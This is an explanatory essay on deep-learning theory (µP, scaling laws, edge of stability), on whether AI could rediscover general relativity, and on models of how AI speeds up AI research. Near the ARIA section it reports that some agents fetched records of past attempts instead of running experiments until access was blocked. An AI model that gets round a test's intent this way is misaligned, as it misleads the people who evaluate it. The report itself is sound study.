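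Greg Yang and Edward Hu looked for a different infinite limit, in which every layer keeps learning. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) they derived the maximal update parametrisation, or µP, a set of rules for how starting weights and learning rates should depend on width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended these rules to the Adam optimiser.

A hidden unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At the start of training the weights have random signs, so most of the terms cancel and the sum grows only as √n. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up and grow as n. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the inputs have a size of about 1, one step can therefore change the sum by about ηn. For η = 0.001, that change is 0.26 at width 256 but 8.2 at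 width 8,192. To keep the change the same, the wider network needs a learning rate 32 times smaller.

The weights that represent individual words don't need a lower learning rate in wider networks, because each word uses its own weights and nothing adds up across the width. If a developer lowered the learning rate everywhere, a very wide network would barely learn these weights. µP therefore uses different rules for different layers, and it also starts the output weights smaller. With these rules, networks of different widths should behave alike, and the best base learning rate for a narrow network should also suit a wide one.

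*Tensor Programs V* first checked this on small networks. Under the standard rules, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under µP it stayed nearly constant. The team then tuned small language models and copied the settings to large ones:

| Small model | Large model | Cost of tuning | Result with µP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
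| 4 million parameters | Translation model, 40 million | Same as five trials on the large model | Median score 35.33 | 35.00 from those five trials |
| 13 million | BERT-large, 350 million | About one training run of the large model | Loss 1.683 | 1.731 with established settings |
| 40 million | GPT-3 design, 6.7 billion | 7% of the large training run | Loss 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

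Higher translation scores are better. When the team copied settings to the translation model or BERT-large without µP, training broke down. The GPT-3 comparison is less controlled than the others: the run with the original settings used a different form of attention by mistake, and the µP run used more precise arithmetic because it kept breaking down otherwise.

These tests support a calculation made two years earlier, but *Tensor Programs V* also describes a puzzle that the calculation does not solve. For tuning on a small model to be useful, the best learning rate must stabilize at a small width while the loss keeps improving at larger widths. The experiments showed that this happens, but the theory did not explain why. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that, among rules of its type, only µP keeps every layer learning at large width without any quantity diverging.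 *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but only for linear networks. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) notes that convergence alone doesn't guarantee that a small network is wide enough to be useful.

### Later tests of µP

Researchers have since adapted µP to many designs, including networks for physical equations and hybrid language models, but a new design can need a new derivation. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds that the learning rate does not transfer in a transformer that normalises its weights, but transfers almost perfectly after the rules are changed. In particle physics, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports that training became clearly unstable when the learning rate was carried over to very large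 networks.

The original tests also seemed to show that settings carry over to other batch sizes (the number of examples per step) and longer training. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) that this requires further rules. For instance, a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate. With such rules, they tuned a 50-million-parameter model and used its settings in a run with about 600 times the compute. They also tuned each type of layer separately, which made the large run 1.32 times as fast as a run with one setting for the whole model.

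In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) question µP's explanation of why learning rates transfer. µP assumes that updates stay much more aligned with the inputs than the weights are, and that this gap grows with width. In their language models, this held only briefly at the start of training. The theory describes networks whose width far exceeds the batch size, but these networks were at most about 6,000 units wide and trained on a million tokens per step.

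After that early phase, the µP learning rate is too low for wide networks. The settings still transfer if developers increase weight decay by the same factor by which µP lowers the learning rate. This shrinks the weights, so each update is larger relative to them, which gradually cancels the reduction. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mostly works by making the start of training gentler. They got similar transfer from a schedule that raises the learning rate gradually, though it could need tuning. The rule was useful even though its main assumption failed early in training, just as Le Verrier's calculation led astronomers to Neptune although he had its mass and orbit wrong.

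Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared µP with plain curve fitting. They trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted the best learning rate as

η = 38.4588 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Doubling the model lowers the rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the fitted rate gave better models than µP at both sizes. After a final phase of training, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 43.5% of questions correctly on a standard English test, against 42.2% with µP.

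This is one comparison on one type of design, and Zhou and colleagues' version of µP combined rules from several papers, so it's hard to say which part fell short. But it also shows how engineering can make a theory less necessary. The growth that µP prevents did not appear in their standard models, because newer transformers normalise the queries and keys in attention. When they left this step out of the calculation, the growth came back.

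### Scaling laws

Researchers found scaling laws by plotting the loss of many trained networks. In the late 2010s they noticed that it falls along a smooth curve as data increase:

L = L∞ + A × P^(−α)

Here P is the number of training tokens, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and A and α are constants fitted to the training runs. Similar laws hold for model size and compute. Companies use them to plan large training runs, although nobody knew in advance that the curves would have this form.

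*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent α from two properties of a text collection. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as the number of preceding tokens, also written n, increases. This decline follows n^(−γ).

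With P tokens of training text, random noise in the measured links is about 1/√P. A model can use only links stronger than the noise, so it can look back over a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

α = γ / (2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so α should be 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, α should be 0.141. Doubling the data should remove 12% of the avoidable loss on the stories and 9% on the articles. Measured learning curves agree with both values of α within the errors, at least over most of the range tested. The theory also implies that the curves for short and long contexts fall on a single curve after rescaling, and they roughly do.

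This result is impressive because nobody adjusted a number to fit the learning curves. But there are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so the team trained language models to estimate it, and the prediction still requires a good deal of training. The prediction also leaves out A and L∞, and the tests covered contexts of only a few dozen tokens. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the general form of the law from the distribution of word frequencies. Other researchers have found power laws even with artificial data that contain none, so language statistics may not be the whole explanation. Simon and colleagues say no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

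### Training where theory said it should fail

In the one-parameter example with the loss (θ − 3)², a learning rate of 1.1 made each step land further from the minimum. In general, if the loss has curvature S in some direction, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηS. When S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Theorists therefore supposed that successful training keeps the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, below 2/η.

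Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training networks on all the examples at every step. The sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it levelled off near 200. The swings began as theory predicted, and the loss sometimes rose, but training didn't break down and the loss kept falling in the long run.

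In 2018 other researchers had already noticed that trained networks had a sharpness near 2/η. In 2020 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues more or less conjectured the whole pattern from experiments with small batches, but did not run the full-batch experiment that would have shown it. After Cohen and colleagues saw the pattern, they calculated how the limit changes with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For one common form of momentum, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η, where β is now the fraction carried over. The sharpness rose to the calculated limit and stopped there.

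The explanation of why training survives came later. Suppose a network swings across a valley by a distance x, while y is its position along the valley. Near the bottom the loss is about

L(y) + ½S(y)x²

When the swings are small, training follows the slope of the loss. As they grow, training increasingly moves towards places where the sharpness is lower. This brings the sharpness back below the limit, and the swings die down. Earlier theory missed this effect because it usually treated the sharpness as constant.

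Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned the explanation into equations for the average path between the swings. The equations accurately predict smoothed loss curves for several practical network designs. *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces the temporary jumps in the loss, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the limit in another way. These theories mainly cover training on all the data at once, whereas developers use small batches, for which the sharpness does not settle at 2/η. Theorists also can't yet explain why the sharpness of realistic networks rises.

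### Kepler's laws or Dirac's equation?

Scaling laws are empirical patterns, as Kepler's laws were before Newton, and partial explanations are only now appearing. The edge of stability also began as an observation, but theorists understand it better and can calculate the average path of training.

µP is the closest to Dirac's equation, because theorists derived it from a requirement on paper and tested it afterwards. However, it says only how the best learning rate changes with width, so someone still has to find the rate on a small network. In this respect it's more like the theory of the Higgs boson, which predicted how the particle would interact but left its mass to experiment.

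Theorists have predicted a few new phenomena that experimenters then found, most clearly lazy training, and also the conserved quantities of training. But both hold most exactly under conditions that theorists chose for convenience. I don't know of any unexpected and important fact about ordinary networks that theorists predicted before anyone had seen it, as physicists predicted the positron.

### Are the optimists right?

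One objection to learning mechanics is that able people have worked on such a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that far more researchers now work on it, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. Another objection is that today's theories describe networks far simpler than language models. They accept this but point out that a theory of one small part can already help, as µP does. Both replies are reasonable, but they give more reason to be patient than to be confident that the theory will succeed.

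Other critics want a theory of data, or an account of how models behave as a whole. Simon and colleagues agree that both are necessary. They compare their own work to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. If they are right, a developer with a successful theory of training might still be unable to predict what a model will be able to do.

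The group thinks AI is unlikely to solve the theory of deep learning on its own, though some people expect AI to understand itself before humans do. The group also thinks people will need to understand the theory anyway to oversee AI systems. The second point is stronger because the first is only a forecast.

The group expects theorists to work with data. Its first piece of advice to newcomers is "Do experiments frequently", because deep learning experiments are fairly cheap and quick, and often reveal something worth explaining.

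## Can present AI systems arrive at a theory as Einstein did?

Simon and colleagues doubt that AI will solve the theory of deep learning on its own. One way to examine such doubts is to ask whether an AI system could have found a known theory. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a possible test of general AI, which is to train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, likewise propose assessing AI systems on whether they can rediscover known breakthroughs.

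### What a model would know in 1911

By 1911 Einstein had published the principle of equivalence, and that year he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. The geometry that Grossmann later found for him was also in print, as were Eötvös's measurements and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A model trained on all this would start with the equivalence principle and most of Einstein's evidence. It would still have to describe gravity with the metric tensor and find the field equations, as Einstein did between 1912 and 1915. A test of whether a model can arrive at the equivalence principle itself would need a training cutoff before 1907.

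The examiners would also have to decide how to grade reasonable wrong answers. A model might propose the Entwurf theory, which Einstein held in 1914, or Nordström's theory, which solved the problem Einstein started from. The model could calculate that both theories get Mercury's orbit wrong, but Einstein knew this about the Entwurf theory and kept it for two years.

### Language models that have read only old text

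Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to derive quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张 [Zhang], 2026), a newspaper article that draws on a feature in Nature, describes the experiment. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it the elevator thought experiment, a version of Einstein's accelerating box. When asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quantum of 1905. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. Zhang says it mostly imitated the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

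The model was very small by current standards. Its sister model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers. Training it took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The largest language models of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶, over 100,000 times as many. Training on English text was also a handicap, because much of the physics and mathematics that Einstein relied on was in German, French or Italian.

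Hla's result is therefore weak evidence of what a large model could do. To learn more from such a failure, a researcher could train a second model of the same size on modern text, which includes general relativity, and ask it to derive the theory step by step. If the second model also failed, the first model's failure would be no evidence about whether such a model could invent a theory.

A larger historical model would help only up to a point, because the amount of old text is limited. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *Introducing talkie*, reports that it has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. Training it therefore took about 2 × 10²² operations, some 25 times as many as training GPT-1905. Developers often train modern models on more than 10 trillion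 tokens, about 40 times as much text as talkie had.

Levine's team also ran into leakage of later knowledge into the training text. Zhang reports that their model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s. Old documents can carry wrong dates, and errors in digitising them can mix material from different periods. Leakage can't explain a failure, but very little of it could make a success worthless. If one in a million of 260 billion tokens came from later books, that would be 260,000 tokens, enough for two novels or a thorough textbook on relativity.

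In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. This lets researchers test the largest modern models, but a model that has read the solution might still recognise the reworded problem.

### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that the obstacle is not size. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The discovery of Neptune can illustrate them:

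- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. If planets pull on their neighbours and there is a planet beyond Uranus, Uranus will drift from its expected path.
- **Induction** finds the rule from many cases. Someone who has watched many planets drift near others concludes that planets pull on their neighbours.
- **Abduction** proposes an explanation for a surprising result. Uranus is drifting, so perhaps there is an unseen planet.

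Abduction can also produce a new rule, and Zahavy argues that Einstein used it this way. Newton's theory made almost no measurable errors, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to replace it. To explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, such a system might well have added a planet, Vulcan. Einstein also could not have deduced his basic assumptions, because deduction starts from assumptions. Zahavy concludes that Einstein jumped from experience to new assumptions by imagining what a falling person feels.

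Language models have no such experience, and Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of the jump. He grants that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. He suggests supplying the missing step with realistic simulated worlds in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the elevator's cable and watching what happens. He offers no experiment showing that language models lack this ability or that simulated worlds would provide it.

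### Did Einstein have to jump so far?

Einstein reached the principle of equivalence without a new measurement, but he had an error signal, because his first attempt to fit gravity into special relativity contradicted the old observation that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Zahavy treats the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a sign that Newton's theory was working well. Newton's theory also left this precise coincidence unexplained, and a theorist can learn from such a coincidence even when the theory's predictions are accurate.

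A theorist can also get most of the way to the principle by algebra, without imagining a fall. A body with inertial mass mᵢ and gravitational mass m_g falls under gravity according to

mᵢ d²x/dt² = −m_g g

where x is its height and g the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, this becomes d²x/dt² = −g. In a box that accelerates upwards through empty space at a rate a, the height of a loose body above the floor obeys

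d²x/dt² = −a

When a = g, the two equations are the same, so nobody can tell the two situations apart by watching things fall. A language model could certainly write down Einstein's further assumption that this is also true for light and clocks. It is less clear whether the model would pick that assumption from thousands of others and keep working on it for eight years.

Dirac's work also counts against the idea that new physics needs bodily experience. He predicted the positron from an equation with four matrices, and it's hard to see what sensation could have helped him. Zahavy accepts that other discoveries came from strong beliefs rather than physical sensations, but if so, a simulated world is not the only possible remedy.

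Einstein's 1913 derivation involved some wrong assumptions, a wrong proof and some arithmetic errors. Zahavy attributes its failure to the assumptions rather than to flawed logic, and he expects current AI systems to be capable of finding and removing mistaken constraints. So even if he is right about the jump, an AI collaborator might have saved Einstein much of the time between 1913 and 1915.

### Proofs with new ideas in them

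AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it harder to treat deduction as a routine skill. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Shalyt and colleagues note that the model combined techniques from two areas of mathematics. According to Zhang, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He added that it still built on ideas in the literature. The same month, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were mostly reusing techniques they had learned from earlier work.

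That description soon understated what AI systems could do. In July the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The construction was hard to follow at first, but mathematicians later explained it geometrically and generalised it. Shalyt and colleagues cite both results as cases in which AI systems went beyond prior knowledge and made unexpected choices.

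These results do not directly refute Zahavy, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences and a proof starts from accepted axioms and an existing question. But the axioms do not specify which construction to try. A mathematician has to think of one before deducing what follows, and that step looks a good deal like abduction. The results are therefore good evidence against the general claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. Einstein also had to find his question himself, and he had no proof checker to confirm his answer.

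### From equations to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues also think creativity is not what AI lacks. They argue that physicists moved from predicting patterns to fitting formulas and then to theories based on principles, while the most prominent AI work has gone the other way. Early programs such as BACON, from the 1970s, searched data for explicit formulas. Recent successes such as GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, predict very well but contain no formula a person could read. The group attributes this reversal to what researchers choose to build, not to a law of AI development.

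They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI has produced the first two kinds, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but they know of no AI discovery of the third kind, which includes general relativity. But their table lists the Higgs mechanism among new equations, so an AI that never invented a framework could, in principle, make a prediction as important as that of the Higgs boson.

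Shalyt and colleagues argue that new ideas are easy to produce and that the hard part is judging which ones deserve years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make this judgement, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most people in a field would accept, whereas a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most of them at first. This seems a better diagnosis than Zahavy's, since it also applies to Dirac and doesn't depend on bodily experience. But Shalyt and colleagues also simplify the history when they write that Einstein sought empirical tests only after he had his theory, because he tested his earlier Entwurf theory against Mercury's orbit in 1913.

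The loss of equations matters especially for theory-first prediction, because Einstein and Dirac both started from a conflict between theories. They could see the conflict because the claims of each theory were explicit. A network that only outputs forecasts gives a theorist nothing to compare with special relativity, and if its forecasts are wrong, its developers can only retrain it.

### Planets without Newton

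In a 2025 paper, *What has a foundation model found?*, Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict accurately also learns the underlying law. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it learned to predict the orbits well. They then had it predict the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that matched its answers, but they did not recover Newton's law. According to Zhang, the model had a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

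For example, suppose someone believes that the acceleration due to a star's gravity weakens with distance as k/r, when it is actually GM/r² for a star of mass M. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius r₀, they can choose k = GM/r₀ and get exactly the right acceleration, and therefore the right orbit. They can choose another k for another planetary system. The mistake shows only when they use the same k at a different distance. At 2r₀, their law gives half the original acceleration, but the true value is a quarter.

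Short-term prediction needs even less physics. In one day the Earth travels about 2.6 million kilometres. If we assume it repeats the previous day's movement in a straight line, we misplace it by about 44,000 kilometres, or 1.7% of the distance. A model can remove most of that error by continuing the curve of the Earth's path, without representing what makes the path curve.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without having found the law. It is weaker evidence that AI systems can't find laws, because the training did not reward this model for using one law everywhere. Shalyt and colleagues point out that programs designed to look for short formulas have recovered many known equations of physics from data. Mullainathan suggests judging AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict.

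### Unknown laws in invented worlds

Leakage is much less of a problem if the laws are new to everyone. ARIA, a British research funding agency, invented five virtual worlds with laws unlike Earth's and kept the details secret so that they would not end up in training data. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how language models tried to discover these laws by experiment. Each world had about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments.

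ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) names Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha as the builders of the system, which they called Albert. It divides the work among several copies of a language model. One explores the world, and then another proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them. A third chooses what to test next, and a fourth runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until the system submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. These were the results for the two models that ARIA discusses in most detail:

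| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of 25 rules, assuming every world had exactly five. No model found all the rules in ecology, genetics or physics. Still, scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both models now have stronger successors.

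The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times per world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30% chance of solving a world in one run would have a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three. Wrong rules were not penalized, so a model could also raise its score by submitting many guesses. Even so, GPT-5.5 found five unfamiliar rules in the chemistry world, which is hard to explain as recall.

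Unlike Einstein, Albert could run new experiments at any time. ARIA measured efficiency as score per minute of running time, which does not show how many experiments each discovery took. In a separate test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material and lost points for every trial. ARIA ran each setup 50 times and found surprisingly little automatic benefit from letting the models write their own optimisation programs or keep notes on strategy between runs. The programs sometimes helped, but in other runs the model spent most of its time debugging them.

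In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of repeating the experiments, until ARIA blocked their access. Looking up old results spoiled the test in the same way as leaked text, but it would be sensible in real research because it takes less work than repeating experiments.

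## How much experiment could better insight replace in AI research?

ARIA scored its AI systems by the minute, but the dispute about compute is over how much progress each experiment brings. Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another, and in his Forethought note Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research thinking by people and AI systems, and Y is the pace at which algorithms improve. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to thinking, and Davidson uses 0.5. ρ sets how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. They are interchangeable at ρ = 1, and each depends more on the other the further ρ falls below zero.

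### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Suppose compute stays fixed while thinking grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4 this is about 5.7, so adding researchers could never make progress more than about 5.7 times as fast as today. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = √(KL), which grows without limit as L does.

| Thinking, compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
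|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The three columns hardly differ with ten times as much thinking, so people who disagree completely about where AI research will end up can expect much the same thing at the start.

In the formula, insight replaces experiment when more thinking keeps research at the same pace with less compute. With a tenth of today's compute, researchers would need 10 times as much thinking to keep that pace if ρ = 0, and about 80 times as much if ρ = −0.2. If ρ = −0.4, no amount of thinking would be enough, because the pace must drop once compute falls below 18% of today's level.

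### Four companies, two answers

The research group Epoch AI argued for a value of about −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

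They could not observe how much progress an extra chip or researcher brought, so they looked at what the companies bought as prices changed. They describe substitution by σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will buy 2^σ times as much compute per employee. Thinking can replace compute without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1.

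Their basic version gave σ = 2.58, which would make thinking a very good substitute for compute. The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and its input is the number of such experiments the company can afford. This gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra thinking without extra experiments does not speed up progress at all.

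An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose a company keeps the same staff at the same wages, the price of compute halves, and the company spends four times as much on research compute. It now buys eight times as much compute as before, and such a large response to the lower price suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. But if its largest model now takes 16 times as many operations to train, a full-size experiment costs eight times as much. The company is then paying four times as much for half as many experiments, which suggests that its researchers cannot do without them.

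Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right. They point out that if the basic version were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. But the version with large experiments has a serious weakness in its data. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. The basic result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling.

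### Davidson's case for a weak limit

Davidson thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that economists measure the effect of having more workers per machine, not abler or faster workers. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is already slightly above the maximum speedup from unlimited thinking at ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the distinction matters for the comparison with Einstein because he is an example of greater ability rather than a larger number of physicists.

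Researchers' ability can enter the formula in two ways. If an able researcher only counts as several ordinary ones, L rises but the ceiling does not change. If able researchers also learn five times as much from each experiment, this has the same effect as multiplying K by five, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 rises from 5.7 to 28. Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestions, such as combining several questions in one experiment, would raise the ceiling in this second way.

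Davidson also questions how far we can trust the formula. Economists usually fit it to data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research thinking by many thousands. The limits tend to look weaker in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever input is plentiful. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. Companies can also pursue several routes to better AI and need only one that uses little compute.

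He adds that, in principle, enough AI systems could work through the arithmetic of an experiment in their reasoning instead of running it. This is true, but the reasoning would also run on chips and would use far more compute than the experiment itself.

He still thinks a strong limit is possible. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10–40%.

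### Tests that mislead at small scale

The main objection to Davidson is that small experiments may give the wrong answer. He replies that algorithms kept improving for a decade while experiments close to full size became scarcer. But Epoch AI thinks much of the measured improvement may come from a few changes that help more as training compute grows, or from better data. If so, companies may have got these gains by training ever larger models, and the last decade is weaker evidence of what they could do with fixed compute.

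Epoch AI gives multi-query attention as an example. An attention layer stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. Normally each head has its own pair, but in multi-query attention all heads share one. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were not obvious. It later became important for large models.

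Here a calculation could have replaced part of the large experiment. A model with 96 layers and 96 heads of 128 numbers stores about 2.4 million numbers per token, or roughly 9 gigabytes for 2,000 tokens at two bytes each. Sharing keys and values across heads reduces this to about 0.1 gigabytes. A model with 6 layers and 8 heads of 64 numbers needs only 25 megabytes without sharing. The calculation shows why the saving matters at large scale, but someone still has to train a large model with shared keys and values to find out whether it gives worse answers.

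Comparisons of loss can mislead in a similar way. Suppose design A has an avoidable loss of C^(−0.10) and design B has 1.2 × C^(−0.12), where C is compute in units of the smallest test. B is 20% worse at C = 1 and 9% worse at C = 100, and it overtakes A only at C = 9,100. A careful researcher could see from the first two tests that the gap is closing and estimate where B will overtake A. But if the measured ratio of the two losses at C = 100 is wrong by just 1%, that estimate could be anywhere from 3,700 to 27,000. Better thinking helps the researcher notice the trend and plan more precise tests, but it can't make the difference between the designs any larger.

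### The acceleration of 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at how AI changes real AI research. The estimate that progress had doubled is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which according to Mowshowitz included the analysis of bottlenecks.

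Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to AI capabilities, and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. With ρ = 0 and equal weights, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes 3², or nine, times as much thinking. Cotra gives a factor of 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

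We cannot infer the value of ρ from these figures. With fixed compute, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 4 times as much thinking if ρ = 0 and 5.2 times as much if ρ = −0.4. Tripling it takes 9 or 22 times as much, respectively. That difference would be easier to detect, but no one can measure research thinking well enough to do so.

Research compute probably wasn't fixed either. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli's estimate that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and that Anthropic had reason to expand research compute by the same factor as its researchers' productivity. On those assumptions, AI accounts for 55% of the part METR attributes to it, or 44% of the whole. The compute assumption is based on Anthropic's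 incentives, not on a measurement of what it bought. But if both inputs did grow by the same factor, the pace of progress would grow by that factor whatever the value of ρ, and we couldn't infer from the acceleration whether thinking can replace compute.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. It measures this by log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, each doubling of compute removes the same share of the remaining avoidable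 loss, so steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly.

Better algorithms could explain the change, but so could a delay. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and used two years of accumulated human research at once. That seems plausible, and a chart of loss against date cannot rule it out. Loss also doesn't capture much of the progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

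### Better ideas or more experiments?

Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a month and 5 of them lead to improvements. It could double the improvements by running 200 experiments with the same success rate, or by choosing better ideas so that 10 in 100 succeed. Only the second would count as insight replacing experiment. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. But a company could have found those efficiency gains either by running more experiments or by choosing better ones, and the gains also mean that its later experiments need less compute.

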